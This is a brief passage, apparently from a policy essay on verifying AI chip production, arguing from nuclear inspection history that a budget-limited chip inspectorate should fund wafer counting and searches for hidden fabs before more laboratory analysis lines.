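An inspectorate could start sooner by renting clean rooms or paying an existing company to run a few lines under supervision. It could begin with the spot checks. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, but inspectors under an earlier system repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites because they concentrated on declared ones. More laboratory work on declared material would probably not have found those sites. A chip inspectorate with a limited budget should therefore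 pay for counting wafers and looking for hidden production before it buys a thirty-first analysis line.
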